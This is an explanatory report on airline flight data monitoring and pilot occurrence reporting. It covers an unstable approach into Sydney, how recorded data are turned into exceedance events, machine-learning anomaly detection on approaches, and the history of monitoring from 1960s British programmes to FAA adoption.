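# Routine flight data monitoring and occurrence reporting in airline safety

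## What airlines record on every flight and what crews report

Flight data monitoring is the routine, non-punitive analysis of data that airliners record on ordinary flights. Airlines use it to find hazards, such as unusually steep descents towards one runway, before anyone is hurt. Some regulators call the practice flight data analysis, and US airlines call it Flight Operational Quality Assurance (FOQA). Airlines also collect occurrence reports, which pilots and other employees write after an event. Some of these reports are required by law and others are voluntary. An event may appear in both sources, only one, or neither.

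### A visual approach into Sydney

On 12 June 2025, a Virgin Australia Boeing 737 flying from Brisbane landed in Sydney without incident at 9:05 am. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), the country's independent accident investigator, still investigated the flight. Its report, *Unstable approach involving Boeing 737, VH-YIL near Sydney Airport, New South Wales* (2025), compares the recorded data with each pilot's account.

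Air traffic control had cleared the crew for a visual approach. The captain, who was flying, should then have changed the autopilot's target altitude from 2,000 feet to 500 feet but missed the step, and the first officer, who was monitoring, did not notice. The aircraft began to level off at 2,000 feet, which put it above the proper descent path. To get back down, the captain disconnected the autopilot and the automatic thrust without first telling the first officer, while they were working through the last items before landing.

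An approach is unstable if its speed, descent rate, path or configuration is outside set limits at a given height. Virgin Australia sets that height at 1,000 feet above the airport. By then the crew must have finished the checklists and put the aircraft in its landing configuration, on the correct path, with a descent rate of no more than 1,000 feet per minute. Otherwise the monitoring pilot must call "not stable" and the flying pilot must abandon the approach and climb away.

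The aircraft's quick access recorder, which stores flight data for easy removal or transmission, logged the timing to the second. The crew selected the final flap setting at 939 feet, three seconds after passing the limit, and the flaps finished moving at 875 feet. They did not arm the speed brakes, wing panels that rise at touchdown to reduce lift, until about 405 feet. The aircraft also descended faster than 1,000 feet per minute for nine seconds, peaking at 1,136. The ATSB judged this too brief to require a climb-away by itself.

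None of that explains why two pilots with nearly 43,000 flying hours between them continued the approach, but their own accounts partly do. The captain believed that the flaps had been selected in time, and told investigators that clearances for visual approaches were unusual. The first officer knew that the flaps were late, but announced that the approach was stable because he saw that the path, speed and descent rate were good. After landing they discussed the approach, and the captain concluded that they should have gone around.

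The ATSB did not record whether either pilot filed an air safety report, the form on which an airline's pilots report an occurrence to the company. A full report would have covered the missed altitude setting, the unannounced switch to manual flying and the first officer's reasoning, but a brief one might have mentioned only the late flaps. Either pilot would have been very unlikely to report that the descent rate was excessive for nine seconds. If the captain had not noticed that the speed brakes were unarmed, and had continued to believe that the flaps were set in time, the captain would have had nothing to report.

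In September 2020, an Air France Airbus A318 on approach to Paris-Orly set off a cockpit warning for flying below its proper path. At 500 feet it was still 26 knots above its target speed with the engines close to idle, but it landed normally. The captain told the French accident investigator, the BEA, that he considered the flight a "non-event", according to BEA's *Incident to the AIRBUS* (2022), while the airline's monitoring programme graded it as a medium risk. Discussing another case in ATSB's *E190 continued unstable approach into Darwin* (2025), Stuart Macleod of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau cited data showing that crews in large air transport operations continue more than 97% of unstable approaches, and that the vast majority end uneventfully. He worried that this reinforces bad practice. An uneventful landing probably also removes the most obvious prompt for writing a report.

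### How the data get from the aircraft to an analyst

The law requires airliners to carry a flight data recorder. Its casing can withstand a crash, and it typically keeps only the last 25 hours of flight, according to *Aviation Safety* (1997), a study by GAO, which audits federal programmes for the US Congress. That suits accident investigators, who need little beyond the final hours. Monitoring also needs data from ordinary flights, and collecting it should not require a mechanic to open a crash-protected box every day. Airlines therefore use a quick access recorder for monitoring, which has no crash protection.

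An onboard flight data acquisition unit gathers values from sensors and digital systems all over the aircraft. It sends one stream to the crash-protected recorder and a second, often more comprehensive one, to the quick access recorder, according to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department's *Flight Data Monitoring* (2025). Each measured variable, such as airspeed, altitude or flap position, is called a parameter. Some quick access recorders already handled more than 2,000 parameters according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Flight Operational Quality Assurance* (2004), which the agency still lists as active guidance. Most parameters gave one value per second, so nine seconds of excessive descent would produce about nine readings.

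In 2004, the FAA described mechanics removing the storage medium from the aircraft during overnight maintenance, then mailing it to the airline's analysis office or sending its contents electronically from the maintenance base. Wireless transmission directly from the aircraft was still an emerging technology. Memory cards and wireless links have since largely replaced tapes and optical disks, and some airlines download the data from a modern solid-state crash-protected recorder instead of using a quick access recorder. Where staff still change the medium by hand, the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department says they do so at intervals of one to several days, so a pilot's report may well reach the safety office before the recording does.

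The recorded data arrive as a string of binary digits. Software uses a map of which bits belong to which parameter to convert them into knots, feet and degrees. After further checks for damaged sensors and faulty recordings, the software searches for exceedances, which are events in which recorded values crossed a preset limit. Airlines choose these limits and have to keep checking them. Early in the processing, the software also hides information that would identify the crew. In American programmes, one trusted person, called the gatekeeper, can still link a flight to its pilots, and does so for a limited time when the analysts need to hear from them. The gatekeeper is usually a captain chosen by the pilots' union.

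### Who reads an occurrence report

In Britain, the law requires people in aviation to report accidents to the Air Accidents Investigation Branch and safety-related occurrences to the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), according to the CAA's *What is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme*. An airline pilot normally starts with the company's air safety report form. The airline's safety staff read it first, and the regulator receives the reports that the law covers.

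An airline can require its crews to report more than the law does. After one of its Embraer E190s flew an unstable approach into Darwin in February 2025, Alliance Airlines reminded its crews that they had to report every unstable approach, however the landing turned out. Other reports are voluntary. Many American operators run an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP), in which employees report events, including their own mistakes, to a review committee with members from the company and the FAA. The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counted 2,079 reports on 1,458 events in the foundation's programme, so some events had more than one report.

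People who do not want to report to their employer or regulator can report to a third party. In the United States this is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs and the FAA funds. The system grew out of a crash on 1 December 1974, when the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance on the approach to Dulles Airport, outside Washington, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) describes both events. The FAA gave the job to NASA because it recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from reporting, as the American pilots' association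 AOPA explains in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*.

Specialists at NASA read every report and remove anything that could identify its writer. When a report points to a hazard, they send an alert to an organisation with the power to act on it, and they put a selection of the reports in a public database. NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* states that they do not check whether the reports are true. The system received 8,846 reports in February 2026, of which airline and air taxi pilots wrote 4,695. Private pilots, flight attendants, controllers, mechanics and dispatchers wrote most of the rest.

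The British equivalent is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme (CHIRP), a charity funded by the CAA and the maritime industry. Reports are confidential but not anonymous, so CHIRP's staff know who wrote them. According to CHIRP's *Reporting Types*, a director or programme manager removes the identifying details, an advisory board gives its opinion where that seems useful, and the matter goes to an outside organisation only if the writer agrees. Reporting to CHIRP complements the legal duty to report but does not fulfil it.

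All of these arrangements must settle what happens to a person who admits a mistake. The usual approach is called "just culture". European law defines it as a culture that does not punish front-line staff for actions, omissions or decisions in keeping with their experience and training, but does not tolerate gross negligence, wilful violations or destructive acts.

### What happened and why

A recorder runs whether or not anyone on board notices anything, so the data include every flight by an equipped aircraft, even those on which nothing went wrong. An airline can therefore calculate how often an event occurs. If it finds 30 unstable approaches in 10,000 recorded flights, it can compare that rate with last year's, or compare one airport with another. These rates describe only the aircraft that carry recorders. When the FAA began promoting monitoring in 1995, it paid for recorders on 15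 Boeing 737s at each of three airlines.

A report exists only if somebody noticed an event and chose or was required to write about it. The total number of events is therefore unknown, and changes in the number of reports are hard to interpret. The Air Charter Safety Foundation received fewer reports in 2025 and took this as an encouraging sign that its members' corrections were working. It also said it would watch for "reporting fatigue", the possibility that people had grown tired of filling in forms, which could explain the drop equally well.

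Flight data alone show at best what happened and not why, according to the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum, a voluntary group of airlines, manufacturers, pilots' associations and authorities. The forum's *Breaking the silos* (2024) adds that for some events they do not even show what happened. In an airprox, for example, two aircraft come too close to each other, but one aircraft's recording is mostly about that aircraft. Weather reports, air traffic data and duty rosters can fill part of the gap, and the forum recommends combining them with the recordings. They still leave out what a pilot saw, expected or misunderstood. Pilots also report concerns that flight data parameters don't cover. Those that airline pilots regularly raise with CHIRP include rosters, fatigue and company policies on sick leave.

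Recordings can also help explain why something happened, because comparing many flights can point to a cause that no single flight would reveal. The GAO described an airline whose recordings showed far more excessive descent rates at one runway than at others. The airline investigated and concluded that air traffic control was bringing aircraft in too high, and the FAA changed the approach. Crew reports often get what happened slightly wrong because they rely on memory after a busy few minutes, as with the Sydney captain's belief about the flaps.

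According to the Hong Kong Civil Aviation Department, a heavy landing should produce a crew report that gives the context, a recorded flight data event that describes the landing, and an engineering report that describes the effect on the aircraft. The department wants airlines to link these records in their databases so that someone who opens one can find the others.

### Four kinds of accident

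Airlines pay most attention to recorded events they regard as precursors, meaning events thought to come before a particular type of accident and make it more likely. Four types of accident matter most here.

| Accident type | What happens | Typical precursor in recorded data |
|---|---|---|
| Runway excursion | An aircraft runs off the end or the side of the runway during take-off or landing | Unstable approach |
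| Loss of control in flight | The crew can no longer keep the aircraft in the attitude, speed and path they intend, for example after a stall | Stall warning |
| Controlled flight into terrain | The crew unknowingly fly a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle, as on TWA Flight 514 | Ground proximity warning |
| Mid-air collision | Two aircraft collide in flight | Resolution advisory, an instruction from the on-board collision avoidance system to climb, descend or change vertical speed |

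The pairings in the last column are based on judgement. Calling a stall warning a precursor assumes that an airline with more stall warnings is more likely to lose control of an aircraft. Whether exceedance rates do predict accidents is a statistical question. Two other questions come before it: how many of the recorded events crews also report, and what each source misses. The last question is whether monitoring flights has made airlines safer.

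## How recorded flight data become events

An airline's count of unstable approaches or hard landings depends on what it records, which readings it trusts and where it sets its limits. Changing any of these can raise or lower the count even if pilots fly exactly as before. The steps from recording to count have changed little since GAO described them in 1997, when only four US airlines had monitoring programmes, though the volume of data has changed a great deal.

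### Recording and checking the data

In 1997 a modern airliner could supply 200 to 500 parameters, and the analysis software typically tested them against 40 to 80 event definitions. *Using machine learning methods in airline flight data monitoring* (Oehling and Barry, 2019) describes one large airline between 2013 and 2016. Its aircraft recorded between 150 and 2,000 parameters, most of them one to eight times per second, and its software had 134 event definitions. If that airline is typical, the amount of recorded data has grown faster than the number of event definitions.

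Aircraft generate far more data than they record. The Boeing 777-200 had more than 60,000 parameters available, and its quick access recorder typically stored about 2,000, according to *Advanced Flight Data Analysis* (van Es, 2002), a paper from the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR.

Some of the data an aircraft records never reaches the analyst, because certain recorders hold readings in temporary memory before storing them and lose those readings if the power fails. In at least two British accident investigations, investigators lost important data because of buffers of up to 120 seconds. In *Flight Data Monitoring* (2013), Britain's CAA therefore recommends buffers of 10 seconds or less.

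Wrong readings cause more everyday trouble. An accelerometer measures the force of a landing in multiples of gravity (g). It can stick and show 1.3 g instead of 1.0 on a parked aircraft, which makes ordinary landings look hard. A fault that hides hard landings is more difficult to spot. If another unit on the aircraft smooths the signal before it reaches the recorder, the brief peak at touchdown disappears and the airline sees no hard landings. When a parameter is unavailable, some recorders alternate rapidly between its lowest and highest possible values, so the airspeed, for example, appears to jump between 0 and 512 knots.

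Analysts and their software can catch many of these faults by comparing parameters that should change together. When an aircraft raises its nose for take-off, the elevators should move, the pitch angle and the g reading should rise, and the switch that senses contact with the ground should then change to "air". Routine flights don't provide this kind of check for warnings that rarely sound, such as fire warnings.

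### Setting a limit

An event definition specifies the parameters to watch, the phase of flight, a limit and, often, how long the value must stay beyond it. Software suppliers provide a standard set, which the CAA advises airlines to adapt to their own procedures. For instance, if crews must have the aircraft in its landing configuration by 1,000 feet, the airline can set trigger levels at 1,000, 800 and 600 feet to separate slightly late crews from very late ones. The flaps on the Virgin Australia flight into Sydney finished moving at 875 feet, so judged on flaps alone, the flight would have triggered only the first level.

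An invented example shows how much these choices matter. Suppose an airline wants to find aircraft that descend too fast on approach. On the usual three-degree path, at 140 knots, an airliner loses about 740 feet per minute. The airline sets one limit that applies from 1,000 feet above the airport and stricter ones from 500, 250 and 100 feet, because a crew has less time to recover as the ground gets closer. The descent rate must exceed the limit for at least three seconds in a row, so that a single gust or bad reading does not count. The table applies these rules to one invented flight.

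| Height above the airport | Limit (feet per minute) | Fastest descent | Time beyond the limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 500 feet | 1,200 | 1,150 | None | No event |
| 500 to 250 feet | 1,100 | 1,180 | 4 seconds | Event |
| 250 to 100 feet | 1,000 | 1,050 | 1 second | No event |
| Below 100 feet | 900 | 700 | None | No event |

Suppose the airline runs the same definition over 10,000 flights. On 50 of them, an experienced pilot who looked at the recording would call the descent a safety problem. The airline does not know that number. The next table, also invented, shows what happens when the airline moves all four limits up or down together, or lengthens the minimum duration.

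| Setting | Flights flagged | Real problems found | False events | Real problems missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits 200 feet per minute lower | 400 | 48 | 352 | 2 |
| Original limits, 3 seconds | 100 | 40 | 60 | 10 |
| Original limits, 6 seconds | 60 | 33 | 27 | 17 |
| Limits 200 feet per minute higher | 24 | 20 | 4 | 30 |

The lowest limits find nearly every problem, but seven out of eight flagged flights are harmless. At a quarter of an hour per flight, reviewing the flagged flights takes 100 hours. With the highest limits, review takes six hours, and 20 of the 24 flagged flights have real problems. The highest limits miss 30 of the 50 real problems, but they look like the best of the four settings to the safety office because it cannot see the problems they miss (last column).

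A limit that is too loose is hard to discover. Oehling and Barry point out that analysts normally discover a badly set limit only when it produces too many events, because they then investigate the false ones and trace the cause. A limit that produces too few events, or none, will probably go unnoticed, since people rarely review flights without events. At their airline, 54 of the 134 definitions did not produce a single event in three years. Some of these probably describe things that never happened there, while others may have had limits that no flight would ever reach, and analysts can't tell which from the count alone.

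An airline can test whether its software misses events it should flag. The CAA suggests replaying old recordings of known incidents to see whether the software flags them, or temporarily lowering a limit until ordinary flights trigger the event. A pilot's report of something the software should have flagged but did not is another clue. However, replays and lowered limits test only events that somebody has already defined.

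### What the reviewers do with an event

Software can detect that a pilot went beyond a limit, but not whether the pilot had a good reason. GAO describes a landing that the software flagged because the pilot used a lot of rudder, the hinged panel on the tail that swings the nose left or right. The monitoring team found that the aircraft had been landing in a crosswind. Pilots often approach in a crosswind with the nose pointing partly into the wind, then use the rudder to line the aircraft up with the runway just before touchdown. The large input was justified, so the team ruled the event invalid and removed it from the database.

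The reading was accurate and did exceed the limit, but the event definition took no account of the wind. The CAA advises airlines to keep erroneous events in the database and mark them as invalid, because a record of them helps to improve the definitions. Ten crosswind landings marked this way would suggest to an analyst that the rudder event needs a condition for wind. The CAA also advises that if the departure route at one airport keeps triggering an event, the airline should write an exception for that airport and keep the event everywhere else. The airline should also ask whether a procedure that regularly triggers events is safe.

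Reviewers cannot look at every event, so the software first gives each one a severity index, a score for how far the flight went beyond the limit or how serious the warning was. In 1997, American airlines used two or three grades. The airline that Oehling and Barry studied used three, called "information only", "medium" and "high", and its ten review pilots looked only at the high events. The pilots spent between a third and a half of their duty time on this. They regraded each of these events from a (the most severe) to f by judging how effective the remaining safeguards were between the event and the most credible accident.

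In the second grading, the reviewers rated 1,982 of the high events as d or worse, which the researchers took as the threshold for safety relevance. They rejected the other 6,654, or 77%. In 6,171 of the rejected cases, the cause was a data error, an event that should not have triggered or another technical fault. The airline had already spent 15 years refining the system, partly to reduce the number of false events. An airline that reported its raw totals of high events would have overstated its problems about fourfold.

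Review pilots' judgement is the best standard available, but nobody had studied how consistently they grade the same event. Comparing different kinds of event is harder still. The CAA suggests rules of thumb, such as treating a 50-degree bank at 400 feet as equal in risk to a ground proximity warning, and a 30-degree bank at 5,000 feet as carrying a tenth of that risk. It accepts that such estimates may be subjective.

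### Trends, and what the airline deletes

Once it has reviewed the events, the airline tracks their rate over time, for example month by month at one airport. How it groups its flights matters as much as the overall rate. The CAA describes a Boeing 767 that landed hard on runway 09 at Bristol. Past recordings showed that the operator's rate of hard landings was unusually high on that runway compared with the other runway at Bristol. The operator had not noticed because it analysed hard landings by airport, and the rate for Bristol as a whole looked normal. It had also never decided what rate of hard landings should prompt action. The CAA now recommends analysing landings by runway, but warns against dividing the data too finely, because a rate based on a few landings is a poor guide to later ones.

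Airlines have traditionally kept the detailed recordings only briefly. Three of the four American programmes in 1997 destroyed theirs, including the details of exceedances, within 30 days and kept only the trend data indefinitely. Early deletion reassures pilots that nobody will go back through their flights. But an airline that discovers in June that its descent limit was too loose cannot recount January's flights. By 2013 the CAA considered it essential to keep at least a significant share of the parameters for long-term comparison, with the identifying details removed.

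It also told airlines to keep a record of their old definitions and limits. In the invented example, lowering the limits by 200 feet per minute would quadruple the number of events, and a later analyst who did not know about the change might conclude that the pilots had become careless.

### Measuring every flight

A programme that analyses only exceedances of fixed limits uses data from very few flights. Van Es examined 8,000 landings by a wide-body aircraft, of which only 25 reached 1.6 g, the limit for a hard landing in his example. Such a programme would not use the other 7,975.

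The alternative is to take the same measurements on every flight, whether or not anything went wrong, and study how the values are spread. For example, if crews at one airport gradually start to land farther along the runway, no landing triggers an event until one passes the fixed limit. A chart of all touchdown points would show the whole group shifting, possibly months earlier. The cause might be a change in pilots' technique or in which runway exits are open. The measurements take little storage because the airline keeps only a snapshot from each flight, not the whole recording. Van Es estimated two megabytes for 10,000 landings at each height measured.

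Van Es's comparison of airports shows that average touchdown loads can hide a tendency towards hard landings. The average was 1.26 g across all airports and 1.30 g at both airport X and airport Y, which also had the same spread of values. A statistical test showed that the difference from the overall average was too large to put down to chance at X but not at Y, probably because the sample included fewer landings at Y. Van Es then compared the full distributions and found that both airports differed from the rest. The difference at Y lay between 1.2 and 1.3 g, which is harmless, but at X it continued into the higher loads, so only X had a tendency towards hard landings.

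He found a clearer case in the speed of aircraft at 500 feet, where airlines typically require the approach to be stable. Across the fleet, fewer than 20% of approaches were 5 knots or more away from the target speed. At an airport he calls Z, already known for fast approaches, over 50% were.

An airline can also use the distribution to choose a limit. In a worked example, the CAA takes the touchdown loads of about 3,000 first officers' landings, which average 1.75 g, and calculates that only one landing in 2,000 should exceed about 2.4 g. The airline could set an alert at that load, which would identify rare landings but not necessarily dangerous ones. The calculation works only if the values follow a bell-shaped curve. When the CAA combined captains' and first officers' landings, the values did not fit one, because the captains landed more softly.

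A large enough sample can also make trivial differences look important. In another of the CAA's examples, pilots who have moved from the Boeing 757 to the 737 raise the nose at take-off 0.3 degrees per second faster than established 737 pilots. The difference is statistically significant, but a pilot has to judge whether it matters for safety.

### Letting an algorithm learn what is normal

Fixed limits and distributions both require someone to decide in advance which individual values to watch. Anomaly detection instead compares whole flights and picks out those least like the rest. Most early studies used small samples, from about 100 flights to 26,000, and often a single aircraft type. Some researchers used machine learning to set ordinary flights aside. In 2012 Mendes, whose work Oehling and Barry summarise, used an algorithm to label 518 of 629 automatic landings as normal, leaving 111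 for people to examine.

Oehling and Barry worked on a much larger scale. They took 1,097,943 flights from March 2013 to March 2016, by about 300 aircraft landing on 895 different runways, and concentrated on the approach, during which more accidents happen than in any other phase. At each of ten points, one nautical mile apart, they took six measurements:

- distance to the side of the runway's extended centreline
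- height above the runway
- airspeed
- angle between the aircraft's track and the runway
- steepness of the flight path
- acceleration along that path

This gave 60 numbers per flight. The researchers chose the measurements but set no limits on them. They put the numbers on a common scale and treated each flight as a point in a 60-dimensional space, where similar flights were close together. An algorithm called Local Outlier Probability then compared how crowded the space was around each flight with how crowded it was around its nearest neighbours. A flight surrounded by similar flights scored close to 0, and one much more isolated than its neighbours scored close to 1. The calculation took 100 hours on a single processor.

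The scores had some connection with safety. They averaged about 0.3 across all flights and 0.56 across flights on which the airline's existing system had already raised a high event.

The researchers sent every flight that scored at least 0.99 to the airline's review pilots, who graded it in the same way as an ordinary event. The pilots judged 22 of the 134 flights (16%) relevant to safety. For the existing system, which uses fixed limits, the share was 23%. One fault, in which the recorded direction of travel briefly dropped to zero, caused 27 of the false alarms, and filtering it out would have raised the share from 16% to 21%. Others were flights that were unusual but not dangerous, for reasons such as weather or an instruction from air traffic control.

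The existing system had detected only five of the 22, so 17 were new. That is a small number for three years of flying, but some of the cases involved manoeuvres for which the airline had no event definition. On three flights the aircraft flew a complete circle on final approach, once at very low altitude, and on three others it swerved off the final approach track as if to avoid something. The reviewers considered some of these flights minor, and only the lowest of the three circling flights counted among the 22.

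Two other approaches, both by Airbus A320s, had gone wrong in several small ways at once. One had set off five medium events, including late flaps, late landing gear and an unstable approach, but no high one, so nobody had reviewed it. The review pilots now gave both flights the second-highest grade they had given any approach. The existing system had detected faults on both flights, but it graded each fault separately, and the airline had chosen not to review medium events. A rule to review any flight with several medium events might have caught at least the worse of the two, without any machine learning.

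The 17 new cases show that the fixed limits left gaps, but not how large the gaps were, because the study did not determine how many dangerous approaches both methods missed. To find out, pilots would have had to review tens or even hundreds of thousands of flights that neither method had flagged, nearly all of them uneventful.

Anomaly detection can also miss common problems, because it treats whatever is common as normal. If many crews fly the same bad approach to the same runway, none of their flights looks isolated. At van Es's airport Z, more than half of the approaches were well off the target speed, so a fast approach there would have resembled many others and might well have received a low anomaly score. His much simpler comparison of that airport with the rest of the fleet showed the problem clearly.

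## Historical records: from British recording programmes to an international standard

Flight data monitoring began in the 1960s, when British researchers put recorders on airliners to learn what the aircraft were subjected to in ordinary service. The recordings also showed how crews were flying, which gradually became the main interest. The practice spread first in Europe and Asia, became established in the United States in the 1990s and became an international standard in 2005.

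### Checking the designers' assumptions

To decide how strong an aircraft must be, a designer has to assume how violent the gusts will be, how fast pilots will fly and how heavily they will land. During the Second World War, American researchers fitted aircraft with a device that recorded peak accelerations and the airspeed at which they occurred. According to Campbell's *The Evolution of Flight Data Analysis*, this was no longer enough by 1950, because engineers now had to allow for fatigue, the damage that repeated loads do to metal, and also needed to know the aircraft's height.

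In October 1962 the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a British government research centre, began continuously recording data from a few airliners in normal service. It ran this Civil Aircraft Airworthiness Data Recording Programme with several airlines and the Air Registration Board, which oversaw the airworthiness of British civil aircraft at the time. The recorders traced 14 parameters (King, 1968, *Civil aircraft airworthiness data recording programme special events relating to airspeed control*). Researchers searched the traces for unusual occurrences and tried to find the cause of each.

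British European Airways, a state-owned airline, also used its flight data recorders to help get permission for automatic landings in worse visibility, according to *The Advance Towards Category Three Automatic Landings* (1971). One of its Trident jets, arriving at Heathrow from Paris, had made the first automatic landing on a scheduled service in 1965, as Airways' *World's First Automatic Landing* recounts. By 1971 the airline could use automatic landing only if the captain could see the runway from at least 100 feet, and it wanted permission to land in the worse conditions known as Category 3. The manufacturer had won the existing permission by making many landings in test aircraft. Recordings from airline service presumably offered many more landings at little extra cost.

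*AIDS* (Ashford, 1978) explains that the British and French authorities also insisted on analysis of recordings from Concorde's commercial flights. They had based their new requirements for the aircraft partly on untested assumptions about such things as turbulence and the reliability of its systems. The paper's title stands for "airborne integrated data system", an early name for the recording equipment. British law still had no general requirement to fit such a system.

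### From loads to crews

A hard landing strains the landing gear whether a gust or the pilot caused it, so predicting how often hard landings will happen requires studying both. Gust loads also depend partly on the crew, because a gust puts more load on a fast aircraft than on a slow one, and the crew controls the speed.

The programme's publications suggest that its focus changed gradually. *Civil aircraft airworthiness data recording programme study of severe turbulence* (King, 1967) dealt with the weather. Reports on how crews controlled their airspeed followed in 1968 and 1969. *Operational and theoretical studies on the effect of pilot action* (Hall and Hutton, 1970) examined what pilots contributed to heavy landings, and *Civil aircraft airworthiness data recording programme a study of normal operational landing* (Hutton, 1974) turned to ordinary landings. This interest in uneventful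 flights came almost three decades before van Es's comparison of airports.

The change was less neat than the order of publication suggests. *Civil aircraft airworthiness data recording programme special events related to airspeed control*, by the programme's special events working party (1969), covers events from as early as February 1963, four months after recording began. It includes a study of flights that exceeded airspeed limits, events airlines would now call exceedances. Researchers were therefore picking out crew handling almost from the start. Campbell lists "the way the aeroplane is operated" among the programme's three aims, alongside the effects of environment and use on the aircraft, and unusual occurrences.

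In July 1969, William Rodgers, answering for the Board of Trade in Parliament, said that recording flight data could help both to investigate accidents and to monitor the standard of safety in aircraft operations (Hansard, 1969). He promised to consult the industry on draft proposals.

Analysing thousands of flights was hardly practical with the early crash recorders. The recorder on the Boeing 707 typically engraved five parameters on metal foil, and an analyst had to measure distances on the foil under a microscope and correct each value. Digital recorders, whose data a computer could search, appeared in the 1970s, but storage was still expensive. Campbell reports that one 40-megabyte disk drive cost 22,450 Australian dollars in 1977, and that analysts discarded flight data as soon as the next tape was ready.

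### British Airways and its special events

Accounts differ on when monitoring started. GAO says British Airways began a programme in 1962 to validate airworthiness criteria, while the European Operators Flight Data Monitoring Forum puts the start in the 1970s. However, British Airways was formed only in 1974, from a merger of British European Airways and the long-haul airline BOAC.

Larder, Powrie and Wright (1997) explain in *Helicopter Operational Monitoring Project* that British Airways developed its programme in the 1970s as part of the national research programme, and that it then grew from a research project into a safety tool. The two sources therefore seem to be dating different events. The 1962 recordings began the research, and in the 1970s British Airways turned it into a monitoring programme of its own.

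British Airways called its analysis software the Special Event Search and Master Analysis (SESMA). The "special events" probably come from the 1960s working party. Cecil (2018) writes in *Behind the scenes of a forty year legacy of Flight Data Monitoring* that the airline and the CAA developed this set of events in the late 1970s, and that many airlines still base their programmes on it. Cecil works for a company that sells monitoring systems, but he has no obvious reason to favour British Airways.

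By 1997 the system covered about 95% of the airline's flights. Staff removed the tape cartridges from the aircraft every day. A robot arm fed them to four replay units, and three minicomputers compared the data with limits for about 65 events. The events included fast approaches and steep banks near the ground, as well as abandoned take-offs and go-arounds, which are often the right decision.

For each event the computer printed the recording from two minutes before to two minutes after. The printout gave the aircraft type, the month, the two airports and a code number, but nothing else that could identify the flight. A pilot representative assessed each printout, and a monthly meeting of managers, analysts and a union representative reviewed the significant ones. If they wanted to know more, the union representative telephoned the captain, which happened for about one flight in a thousand.

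Only one person, called the "key" person, could use the code to find the captain's name. The job was like the American gatekeeper's, but Larder and colleagues expected an airline manager to do it, so pilots had to trust that manager not to use the name against them. The airline had negotiated rules with the union, and Larder and colleagues also credit the regulator, which had been closely involved for nearly 30 years without breaking anyone's confidence.

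The airline also studied ordinary flights. To find out how quickly pilots normally raised the nose at take-off, for example, it could lower the limit until every flight gave a reading. A later tool, MAXVALS, stored each flight's highest values for many parameters.

Larder and colleagues were arguing for similar monitoring of helicopters, and Shell Aircraft paid for the project. They report that British Airways was "totally convinced" of its programme's value, but they do not measure how much safer the programme made the airline.

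### Other early programmes

In the United States, Trans World Airlines (TWA) also started early. In the late 1960s it monitored a few parameters from approaches and landings, using data taken from its flight data recorders when they came in for periodic maintenance. All Nippon Airways began its programme in 1974. Japan Airlines, which had been monitoring flights for more than 15 years by 1997, installed a printer in the cockpit so that pilots could check their own performance without anyone having to telephone them.

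GAO counted at least eight airlines outside the United States with programmes more than 25 years old in 1997. Some of these airlines may have monitored only the aircraft at first, since GAO also says that early systems collected airworthiness data and covered crew operations only later. TWA's early start seems to have led to little, because GAO listed the airline in 1997 among those still considering a programme.

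Airlines that came later did not have to build everything themselves. Suppliers had been selling monitoring systems since the mid-1980s, according to Cecil.

### How the idea reached the United States

The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent non-profit, did the most to bring monitoring to American airlines. It held a workshop in Taiwan in 1989 and another in Washington in April 1990. More than 100 people from 17 countries attended the second, where the foundation's members from abroad described their programmes. The foundation's president recalled both workshops in a foreword to its 1998 reprint of the GAO report and called the Washington one a catalyst.

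In 1991 the FAA chose the foundation to study the idea. The foundation's report coined the term "Flight Operational Quality Assurance" and recommended a voluntary demonstration programme. GAO dates the report to 1992, but the foundation's reprint gives 1993. The foundation concluded that monitoring would improve safety at large airlines more than any other human factors programme in the FAA's research plans. It based this on the good experiences of its international members, which had already chosen to monitor their flights, so the claim was closer to a recommendation from satisfied users than to a measured result. More than 25 airlines outside the United States had programmes by then, according to *80 Years of Aviation Safety* (Werfelman, 2025).

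The FAA announced its demonstration project in February 1995 and started it that July, with $5.5 million for three years. It gave United, Continental and US Airways recorders for 15 Boeing 737s each, and bought them analysis software where they needed it. The airlines paid for installation, maintenance and staff, and had to reach an agreement with their pilots' unions. By August 1997 United had data from more than 25,000 flights and was already correcting problems. The other two had started in late 1996 and were still mostly collecting data.

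Alaska Airlines, the fourth American airline with a programme, got its first recorders from a different FAA project, which measured the loads on aircraft to check airworthiness standards. The airline used the same equipment to monitor its crews' flying. British airlines had moved from measuring loads to monitoring crews about 20 years earlier.

The FAA decided not to make monitoring compulsory. The project's manager thought compulsion would stifle innovation, meet resistance from airlines and pilots, and probably produce programmes that met only the minimum requirements.

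### Why American airlines waited

GAO interviewed the ten largest American passenger airlines and the four unions that represented their pilots. All said they needed better protection for the data. They feared punishment, publicity and lawsuits.

Pilots worried that the FAA or their own managers would use recordings against them. In its letter of February 1995, the FAA promised not to take enforcement action based on data from a monitoring programme. A letter is easier to withdraw than a regulation, though, and the FAA had still not issued a regulation by the end of 1997. Its lawyers argued that it could not legally promise to do nothing if the data revealed an unsafe aircraft or an unqualified pilot. The unions replied that the FAA had already made such a promise, without exceptions, for cockpit voice recorders. Agreements between airlines and unions generally ruled out discipline based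 on the recordings and required de-identification, usually within seven days.

The fear of publicity arose because the Freedom of Information Act gives the public access to many government records. Airlines kept the data themselves and let FAA staff see only combined trends, on airline premises. In October 1996 Congress barred the FAA from disclosing safety information that airlines volunteered, if disclosure would discourage them from providing it. The FAA was still writing the necessary rules a year later.

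Lawsuits were harder to guard against, because after a crash the victims' lawyers can ask a court to order the airline to hand over relevant documents. Two courts had ruled on similar safety records. After a USAir crash at Charlotte in 1994, a court in South Carolina ordered the airline to produce its documents, but only for use in that case. It reasoned that airlines compete on safety and are tightly regulated, so they would keep examining themselves anyway. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, in 1995, a court in Florida protected reports from the airline's safety action programme unless the plaintiffs could show a pressing need for them.

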